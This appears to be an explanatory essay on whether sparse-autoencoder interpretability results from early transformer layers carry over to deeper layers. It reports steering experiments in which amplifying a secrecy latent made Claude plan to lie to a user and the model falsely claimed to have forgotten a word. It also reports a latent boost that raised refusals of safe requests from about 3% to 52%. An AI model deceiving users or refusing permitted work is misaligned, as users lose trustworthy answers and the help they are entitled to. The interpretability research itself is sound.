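# Why success in interpreting early transformer layers may not carry over to deeper layers

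## What counts as success in interpreting a layer?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks, not just their inputs and outputs. Most of the work now concerns large language models built as transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, twelve in a small model and several dozen in a larger one. Researchers usually study one layer at a time, and their methods work better on some layers than on others. Good results on the first few layers may therefore show that a method works, or only that those layers are easy to interpret. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what counts as a good result, and researchers use the phrase for at least three different achievements.

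### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, called the embedding, is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It depends only on the token, so "bank" gets the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Any information about context has to come from the layers.

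Each layer (or "block") has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

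Neither part overwrites anything. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as its input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

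Unrolled from the start, this becomes

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. After one layer the residual stream is a sum of three terms, and one of them is the embedding itself. After twenty layers it is a sum of 41. At the end of the stack the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

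A model's activations are the vectors it computes between its input and its output. Models differ in their number of layers, so it helps to give a layer's position as a percentage of the total, called its relative depth. The early layers are roughly the first third, the late layers are the last tenth, and the middle layers are the rest.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to take an activation apart is neuron by neuron, and in some networks this works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where many neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for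 city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. To learn that this neuron is active is to learn very little. (A neuron that responds to one concept only is monosemantic.)

The problem is worse in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give the same model with entirely different coordinates. So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. They work on the assumption that a feature, some property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the distance along it gives the feature's strength.

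The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

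The pentagon also shows a drawback of superposition. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbour is inactive. The two directions further away read −0.81. A nonlinear function with a small threshold can set all of these false readings to zero. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their sum points along the direction of the feature between them, which reads 0.62, while the two active features read only 0.19 each. The arrangement is useful only if such combinations are rare. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them.

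Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They add that the main tool for undoing superposition can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. The tool's success is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem.

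### Sparse autoencoders

The tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They define the encoder and decoder, for an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, as

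$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder's output $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each entry is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. We use the word "latent" to distinguish the entries of the SAE's dictionary from the model's features, since how well the two match is an open question.

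Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for one fewer active latent. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of their number, which also pushed all strengths towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty by using a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents. They compared SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

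This loss does not measure meaning. It rewards an accurate copy made of few parts, and researchers hope that the parts that produce such a copy are also the ones the model uses.

### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. If three tokens activate 30, 40 and 50 latents, L0 is 40. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range.

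The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures how bad the copy is:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a predictor that always outputs the mean. If the SAE's error is 3 and this predictor's is 20, FVU is 0.15 and the explained variance is 85%. FVU doesn't measure how errors affect the model's output, so a small FVU can occur with a large functional loss.

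Delta loss directly tests how well an SAE's reconstruction works in place of the real activation. Researchers substitute the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record how much the model's prediction loss rises. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives typical values for layer 12 of the Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters. A TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had a delta loss of 0.170, which means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 16% on (geometric) average. Delta loss was 0.276 with an L0 of 20, and 0.339 with an L0 of 40 but only 4,096 latents. A delta loss is therefore hard to interpret without the L0 and the number of latents.

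Some studies convert delta loss into a "loss recovered" percentage, where 100% is the untouched model and 0% is the model with the activation set to zero. Even a flawed reconstruction of the residual stream can score very high on this scale, because zeroing the whole stream ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

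The automated interpretability score rates each latent separately. Karvonen and colleagues use a version called detection, in which a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. The model then gets new passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the model's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5 when there are equal numbers of both kinds. In another version, called simulation, the model predicts the latent's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, so guessing gives zero. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes skipping the written description and scoring the activating passages themselves.

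Scores of this kind can reward a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "any instance of *stop*" scored well. The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation, and found that these choices together moved the scores more than the type of SAE did. Averages were fairly stable. On Pythia-160M, a small open research model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten latents with the best detection scores on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. This suggests a rule of thumb that averages from a single pipeline, applied to every layer of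 a model, can support a claim that one layer is easier to interpret than another, while scores from two papers with different judges and texts mostly cannot.

### Rebuilding, describing, explaining

These scores do not all measure the same kind of success. Suppose we want to interpret a middle layer's activation at the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is".

An SAE may *rebuild* this activation from forty latents with a low FVU and a small delta loss. It has then compressed the activation successfully, which in principle requires no understanding. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct perfectly, with one latent for every possible activation, but would be completely uninteresting.

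Researchers may also *describe* the parts. They might label one of the forty latents "capital cities" and confirm that the label predicts where the latent is active. Automated interpretability scores and judgements of monosemanticity measure this kind of success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes descriptions of what activates a component from descriptions of what its activation causes, and recommends having both. The scores above test only what activates a latent, so a latent with a perfect label may still have no effect on the answer.

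To *explain* how the model got from "France" to "Paris" is to say which attention heads moved information about the country to the last position and which MLPs used it to produce the capital. The evidence comes from interventions. Researchers can copy an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into this one and see whether the output changes to "Rome", or remove a component (an ablation) and see whether the model still answers "Paris". They can also draw an attribution graph, a map of which learned features drive which others on one prompt. Complete explanations are scarce. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. The well-understood cases tend to be tiny models, such as a transformer trained on modular addition that turned out to use a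 Fourier transform.

SAEs do not directly reveal a layer's mechanisms. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they decompose the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, "but not the mechanisms themselves", which are in the weights and nonlinearities. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) attributes this to the loss function, which covers only one layer's activations and has no term for the computations that produce or use them.

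Progress on one criterion doesn't guarantee progress on another. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE was slightly worse than rival designs at reconstruction but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. Saying that early layers are "easier to interpret" can therefore mean at least three things. For example, an SAE could reconstruct the output of a model's second block almost perfectly, using accurately labeled latents, even if nobody knew how the block computed that output.

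### Two meanings of "layer 0"

Studies number layers differently, so comparing depths requires knowing where each study starts counting. Barez and colleagues' equations use index 0 for the embeddings, before any block has run. Lieberum and colleagues use "layer 0" for the first block, and their residual-stream SAEs at layer 0 take the activations *after* that block's attention and MLP. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, follows the same convention as Lieberum and colleagues.

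An offset of one block matters little in the middle of a deep model, but at the front it determines whether a vector can contain any context. It also changes relative depth. Gao and colleagues place layer 8 of GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through its twelve blocks, which is correct if layer 8 means the output of the ninth block. If it meant the output of the eighth, the figure would be two thirds.

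### The worry in three premises

The worry that early success may not carry over to deeper layers combines three claims: early layers are especially easy to interpret, the methods earned their reputation there, and what matters for safety is not available near the input. Any of these could be false without the others. If the first is false, success in early layers was a fair test of the methods. If the second is false, the methods' reputation does not depend on early layers. If the third is false, failure in deeper layers matters less.

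*Early layers are easy because they are close to a lookup from tokens.* In the first blocks the residual stream is still the embedding plus a few additions, so a dictionary with one entry per common token might capture much of it. Barez and colleagues describe early activations as closer to the input embeddings, and He and colleagues suggest that early layers hold simple local features, which an SAE can reconstruct more easily. Some latents behave like entries in a lookup table. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines single-token latents, which fire on one vocabulary item and its variants. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 66.5% of them belonged to tokens that rank between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% of the polysemantic latents. The paper suggests that such tokens are common enough to warrant their own representation and, unlike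 function words, do not depend much on context. Early layers also join word pieces into one representation (detokenization), which on this premise is a lookup keyed on a few tokens instead of one.

*Confidence in the methods rests on results from early layers.* This historical claim holds if the findings that persuaded researchers to trust SAEs and related tools came from the first layers of large models, or from models so shallow that they have few other layers. Trusting the same tools at 50% depth would then be an extrapolation.

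The content that matters for safety is in the middle layers. The model has to assemble a plan, or an intention to mislead, from many tokens. This takes several layers and has to happen before the late layers determine the next word. Results from a recent method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), are consistent with this. The J-lens translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later. Barez and colleagues report that its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers converged on the model's output.

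## Which layers did the well-known successes come from?

The second premise is that confidence in these methods comes from early-layer results. This is roughly true for image models. For language models, however, the first prominent SAE result came from a network too small to have separate early and late layers, and most of the prominent results since then came from the middle layers of large models.

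### The first five layers of InceptionV1

In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. Many of these neurons were already monosemantic, so the team trained no dictionary. To study a neuron, the team looked at images that activated it strongly, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. The team sorted the neurons into families, such as curve detectors, triangle detectors and eye detectors.

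The team could sometimes use the weights to explain how a neuron detects a feature. Many first-layer neurons are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle with a particular side dark. Some second-layer neurons take input from both a filter like this and one with dark and light switched, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. The third layer combines short edges into lines and small curves. By the fifth layer, there are boundary detectors, which combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, such as a change in colour or in the fineness of a texture.

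The team said it started with these layers partly because they are easier to study. They are close to the input, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and they have relatively few neurons. The fifth layer was still hard to interpret, because many of its neurons had no simple description in terms of edges and colours but weren't yet specific to any object. The team also studied the neurons unevenly, planning whole articles about some and spending only a few minutes on many others.

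Researchers also applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 first, and found interpretable features there. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, then applied them to the next five layers. Each of these layers splits into parallel branches, which can specialise in different kinds of feature. Bozoukov called this specialisation "an enigma" in the later layers, and found examples of it in all five.

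### A language model with one layer

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single block, whose MLP had 512 neurons. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion data points from the MLP's activations, and examined one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. They claimed that several latents were specific causal units matching no single neuron, that the typical latent was interpretable, and that the latents together accounted for a non-trivial part of what the MLP computed.

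Having only one layer made the second half of a description, what a latent causes, much easier to get. Nothing follows this MLP except the step from the residual stream to token scores. Suppose that a latent has direction $d_i$ in the space of the 512 neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, each unit of its strength then adds

$$W_U\,W_{\mathrm{out}}\,d_i$$

to the scores, where $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the MLP's second matrix and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into one score per token. A researcher can multiply this out and see which next tokens the latent favours. In the middle of a forty-layer model, another twenty blocks read the latent's direction, and its effect on the output depends on what they do with it in each context.

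A one-layer model has no middle layers, so this result could give no direct evidence about them, and the premise holds to that extent. But the result also gives little evidence about the early layers of large models. The first block of a forty-layer model produces input for 39 later blocks, whereas this model's only block had to produce the prediction. Bricken and colleagues chose the model because it was, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", not as a sample of early layers.

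### Halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP, so training takes less compute. They also expected the middle layer to be "likely to contain interesting, abstract features". This expectation is close to the third premise, and it guided their choice of layer before they had any SAE to inspect.

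Their remaining reason was cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each write part of one feature. The residual stream is a running sum, so an SAE at layer 20 can recover a feature that layers 12 to 18 wrote in pieces. It can't properly recover one that layers 18 to 24 write, because the later layers haven't added their pieces yet. Templeton and colleagues considered this problem fundamental and thought their choice only partly avoided it.

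The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

Templeton and colleagues claimed that many latents responded to abstract concepts and also caused the matching behaviour. One latent seemed to represent errors in code. It fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it could not be a lookup keyed on the current token. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers fixed it at three times its usual maximum while the model read correct code, the model made up an error message. When they made it strongly negative on the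 code with the misspelling, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced.

The SAE also picked up intermediate steps of an inference. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured which latents most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The top five were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, although the prompt mentions neither California nor the Lakers. The researchers admitted the example was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the influential latents mostly represented the input or the output, and the researchers suspected the interesting computation had happened before or after the layer they had chosen. Success at 50% depth therefore doesn't guarantee success at 30% or 70%, even in the same model.

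The best-known latents related to deception also come from these SAEs. They include latents for treacherous turns, manipulation, secrecy, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Fixing the secrecy latent at five times its maximum led Claude to plan, while "thinking out loud", to lie to the user. In another test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot deliberately forget a word. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Raising this latent to twice its maximum made the model repeat the word and explain that it couldn't really forget it.

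These demonstrations are striking but weak evidence that the SAE had found the model's own deception. The texts that most activated the latent for biding one's time include stories of people waiting for revenge, which any model trained on fiction has to represent. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies differs from lying, and claimed only that such latents seemed plausibly useful for safety.

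The Sonnet result also provides limited evidence about depth because the researchers changed other things at the same time. Between the one-layer model and Sonnet, they changed the depth, the size of the model, the size of the dictionary and the place where they took activations (from MLP neurons to the residual stream). The method still worked after all of these changes, but isolating the effect of depth would require comparing SAEs of the same kind at several layers of one model.

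### Five sixths of the way through GPT-4

Gao and colleagues went deeper still, training their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small for the same reason, after SAEs on the last layer had given worse results in early tests.

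The central claim of "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is that reconstruction error falls predictably as the dictionary and the computing budget grow. Even in the 16-million-latent SAE, only 7% of latents were dead. The latents found in GPT-4 tended to be more complex than those in GPT-2 small. Some fired on one concept in several languages, and some on technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

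The two best-known results on large models came from 50% and 83% depth, so neither fits the premise that the successes came from early layers. But they succeeded mainly at describing what the layers represent. The Sonnet SAEs may have left as much as 35% of the variance unexplained, and splicing the SAE into GPT-4 cancelled the benefit of most of its training. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody had yet reconstructed a deep layer well, but researchers had found interpretable latents in deep layers.

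### Public SAEs for every layer

The resources required help explain why these projects settled on single layers. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk space to store activations for eight billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They say SAE work on more modern models had normally used the residual stream at a single layer. Their own release was meant to change this, and others followed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered the five sizes of Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) covered seven of the team's models. He and colleagues covered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.

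The table gives the coverage of the residual stream in these releases. Width is the number of latents, and layer numbers count from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Widths available at every layer | Widest SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16k, 65k | 1M, at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16k, 131k | 1M, at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | none | 131k, at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
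| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 18 to 62 | 16k, 256k | 1M, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 24 to 64 | 32k to 128k, depending on the model | the same at every layer |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 28 | 16k, 65k | the same at every layer |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 36 | none | 65k, at layers 0 to 8 |

Even where public SAEs cover a whole model, the middle layers have received the most attention. The widest SAEs for Gemma 2 are about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the first of these is at layer 5, or 23% depth, which counts as early but is well past the first few blocks. Lieberum and colleagues trained several other widths at one layer only, and in both smaller models that layer was exactly halfway through. They also used the halfway layers for their main comparison of sparsity with reconstruction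 quality.

McDougall and colleagues added crosscoders to capture features that span layers. Crosscoders are dictionaries trained on the activations of several layers at once, in this case the same four depths as the widest SAEs. For the two smallest models, they also released cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer and approximate the MLPs' computation instead of reconstructing activations.

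One release does cover early layers more than late ones. For Qwen3-8B, the largest of their three models, He and colleagues have so far published SAEs for only the first nine of 36 layers, with the rest to follow, so judging SAEs on that model alone would mean judging them on its first quarter. But they demonstrated what the SAEs can do on deeper layers of the smaller models. They made the models refuse more requests by adding the direction of one latent to the residual stream, at layer 18 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 in Qwen3-4B, both past the halfway point. In the 4B model, refusals of unsafe requests on one test set rose from 68.5% to 95%. Refusals of safe requests also rose, from about 3% to 52%, so the latent's effect was strong but not very precise.

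Reconstruction quality varies a good deal with depth, so publishing an SAE for a layer does not mean it succeeds there. Wide coverage also doesn't mean that confidence in SAEs is growing. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team that produced the most complete Gemma release had by then given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### What researchers have said about depth

None of these works states the worry about depth in full, but several state part of it. The InceptionV1 team said that early layers were easier to study. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs at different layers of GPT-2 small and wrote that earlier layers "(unsurprisingly)" had better explanations in terms of short token patterns. Later layers did better on other measures, including how well single latents recovered known concepts, so they did not conclude that earlier layers were better to study.

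The more common worry was about model size. Templeton and colleagues asked whether "more fundamental differences in how large models operate" might stop the method from carrying over. When Anthropic announced their results, it described a similar scientific risk, that "large models behave differently to small ones", and considered the millions of features from Sonnet's middle layer a sufficient answer.

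Whether a method works on a large model is a separate question from whether it works in deeper layers. A team could have trained an SAE on the first layer of Sonnet and shown that the method worked on a large model without learning anything about its middle layers. The researchers chose the middle layer, so their result bears on both questions, but they didn't compare layers at different depths. McDougall and colleagues come closer to a concern about layers when they write that the focus on single layers left open how to extend the work to circuits that cross many layers. That concern applies equally to an SAE at 50% depth and one at the first block.

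## How close are the first layers to a lookup table?

Most of the well-known SAE results on large models came from middle layers, so the methods' reputation doesn't rest on the early ones. The early layers may still be unusually easy because, according to the first premise, they are close to a lookup from tokens. This is exactly true before GPT-2's first block runs, when the activation at each position depends only on the token there and its position in the text. How much of the lookup remains after later blocks depends on how it is measured. Under a strict definition, latents for single words nearly vanish after one block, but SAEs two thirds of the way through the same model still have many latents for common tokens.

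### Before any attention

GPT-2 keeps one vector for each of its 50,257 tokens and one for each of the 1,024 positions in its longest input. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write the activation at position $i$, before the first block, as

$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i$$

where $e_{t_i}$ is the token's vector and $p_i$ the position's. There are about 51 million possible sums. A dictionary with one entry per token and one per position needs only 51,281 entries and rebuilds every sum exactly, with two entries active each time. Its FVU and delta loss would both be zero, and its labels ("the token *France*", "position 5") would be perfect. Nobody would learn anything from it about how the model processes text.

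Real SAEs come fairly close to this ideal. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained an SAE with 24,576 latents at the input of each of the model's twelve blocks. The one at the first block explained 99.15% of the variance, and replacing the block's input with the SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss from about 3.3 to 3.32. But it used about twelve latents per token instead of two. A fifth of its latents were dead, which left about 19,700 for 50,257 tokens, so tokens had to share latents. Even an SAE with enough latents might miss the exact solution, since its encoder has to identify the token with one matrix multiplication and a threshold.

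### What one earlier token adds

Suppose attention now mixes in one earlier token. There are 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, ordered pairs of tokens. A dictionary of 24,576 latents, with one latent per pair, would cover about one pair in 103,000. Storing a direction for every pair would take nearly 8 terabytes for one layer of a very small model. With two earlier tokens, there are 127 trillion combinations.

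This is a worst case, partly because attention only adds vectors to the residual stream. When a head in the first block attends to an earlier token, it adds a vector that depends on that token and its position, scaled by the attention weight. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, so thirteen dictionaries of 51,281 entries each, one for the current position and one per head, would cover everything in the residual stream after the first attention step except a constant. That is about 670,000 entries in total, although the number active would grow with the number of tokens attended to. The MLP can make separate entries for pairs necessary because it applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Its output for "sap" followed by "iens" need not be a combination of anything it would produce for the two pieces separately.

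Real text also uses very few of the possible pairs. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) counted short token sequences in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and found many that were over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence of the same kind. An SAE can greatly reduce its average error by memorising these common sequences and reconstructing the rest only roughly.

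The results for Bloom's next SAE are consistent with this. It has the same width and reads the residual stream after one complete block, yet it explained 98.37% of the variance with about 15 active latents. If the model had given every pair its own unrelated direction, the SAE should have failed badly. Reconstruction does get worse in later layers, but gradually.

The number of possible token sequences is also a problem for engineers who want a real lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a component that stores vectors for short sequences and adds them to the model's own computation. *Memory Grafting* (2026) explains that listing every possible sequence is infeasible, so Engram uses hashing, in which a fixed function assigns each sequence to a row in a much smaller table. Unrelated sequences can share a row, so Engram uses several such functions to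 limit the damage from collisions, and a gate suppresses retrieved vectors that don't fit the context. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has these tables in blocks 2 and 15. So a literal lookup table can sit beyond the first few blocks, and such a table still relies partly on context.

### Latents for single words

The most detailed count of lookup-like latents is in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, by Seonglae Cho and colleagues. They examined 3.9 million SAE latents from six models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs came from three families, or groups trained with similar recipes.

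They count a latent as standing for a single word if the twenty tokens that activate it most strongly meet three conditions. The relative gap between the two strongest activations, $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$, must be at least 0.3. At least 60% of the twenty tokens must be one word or its variants. The top token must be a complete word. One latent that passes stands for "Manhattan". Its second-strongest activation is about half its strongest, and 87% of its top tokens are forms of the name.

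In GPT-2 small, 364 latents pass. Of these, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no later layer has more than four.

The 91% is less informative than it looks, because "layer 0" in Bloom's SAEs is the residual stream *before* block 0, which is just the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAEs, lists this location in its entry for the first of them, *0-RES-JB*, and follows the same convention for layer 2 in *2-RES-JB*. Latents at layer 0 cannot respond to context, so we should expect single-word latents to be most common there. The fall from 331 to 17 is more informative, because it shows that one block of attention and MLP removes about 95% of the latents that meet the strict definition.

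A second oddity is that only 1.35% of the latents at layer 0 pass, even though every activation there is a token plus a position. (The paper's headline figure of 1.48% divides the number of passing latents in all twelve layers by the number of latents in one layer.) This is partly due to the complete-word condition. Without it, 4,227 latents pass across all layers instead of 364. But even if all 4,227 were in layer 0, more than 80% of that layer's latents would still fail one of the other two conditions. Many of these failures probably occur because tokens share latents. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most common tokens have their own latents, while rarer ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. A layer can therefore be a perfect lookup table even if nearly all of the latents trained on it fail a test for single words.

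For the same reason, the lower figures for larger models are hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues report 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B, and describe a decline with scale. But Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and these SAEs have 16,384 latents, so each latent has far more tokens to cover than in GPT-2. Unlike the GPT-2 SAEs, the "layer 0" Gemma SAEs also read the residual stream after the first block, so the comparison mixes model size with depth.

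The claim that single-word latents are spread over many layers in Gemma has a similar problem. For the layer-by-layer counts in that model, the researchers switched to a detector that compares each latent's direction with the model's token embeddings and accepts only latents whose gap is in the top 1% for their layer. It can therefore count no more than about 164 latents in any layer, and the counts for the first twelve layers of Gemma 2 2B run from 82 to 157. A detector with this ceiling would show an even spread whether or not one existed.

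### How much changes between the first layers

Cho and colleagues also compared the SAEs' dictionaries at neighbouring layers. They took the 50 directions that account for most of the variation among the latents' directions at each layer, and measured how well the two 50-dimensional subspaces line up:

$$\mathrm{align}(\ell, \ell+1) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces. A value of 1 means the subspaces are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

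In GPT-2 small, the alignment between layers 0 and 1 was 0.26, while later pairs of adjacent layers averaged more than 0.9. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream would score about 0.22, so by this measure the dictionaries on either side of the first block are only slightly more alike than chance. About 87% of the latents at layer 0 had no close match at layer 1, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2.

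Gemma 2 2B also had a low value, 0.23, between layers 0 and 1. But its values did not level off afterward as GPT-2's did. They were 0.34 to 0.42 over the next four steps and averaged 0.51 after that. Since Gemma's layer 0 comes after the first block, its first step covers the second block. In GPT-2, the sharp break is between the embedding and all later layers. This is good evidence that the first block does something special, but it gives little support for extending that claim to the first third of the network.

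### Removing single-word latents

To test whether the model depends on these latents, Cho and colleagues subtracted one latent's contribution from the activation wherever the latent was active, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the model's score for the latent's token fell. As a control, they removed other latents of similar strength. They tested seven combinations of model and SAE at full depth, 208 layers in all. In 178 of these layers, removing single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls did.

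The effect generally grew with depth in the Gemma models. For Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers, which reduces a token's odds against any unaffected token by 2%, and 0.262 in the last quarter, which reduces them by about 23%. But early removals had 4 to 16 times the total effect of late removals on the predictions that can be read out of later layers.

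Both depth trends may come partly from the measurements. The researchers tracked the score for the latent's word as the *next* token. An early latent for "Manhattan" records that the current token is "Manhattan", and there is little reason to expect that removing it would make the model less likely to output "Manhattan" again. A late latent is close to the output and can affect that score directly. Removing an early latent can also disrupt more layers, because more layers follow it. In a 26-layer model, layers in the first quarter are followed by about 22 others on average, and those in the last quarter by about three. This alone could explain much of the difference in total disruption.

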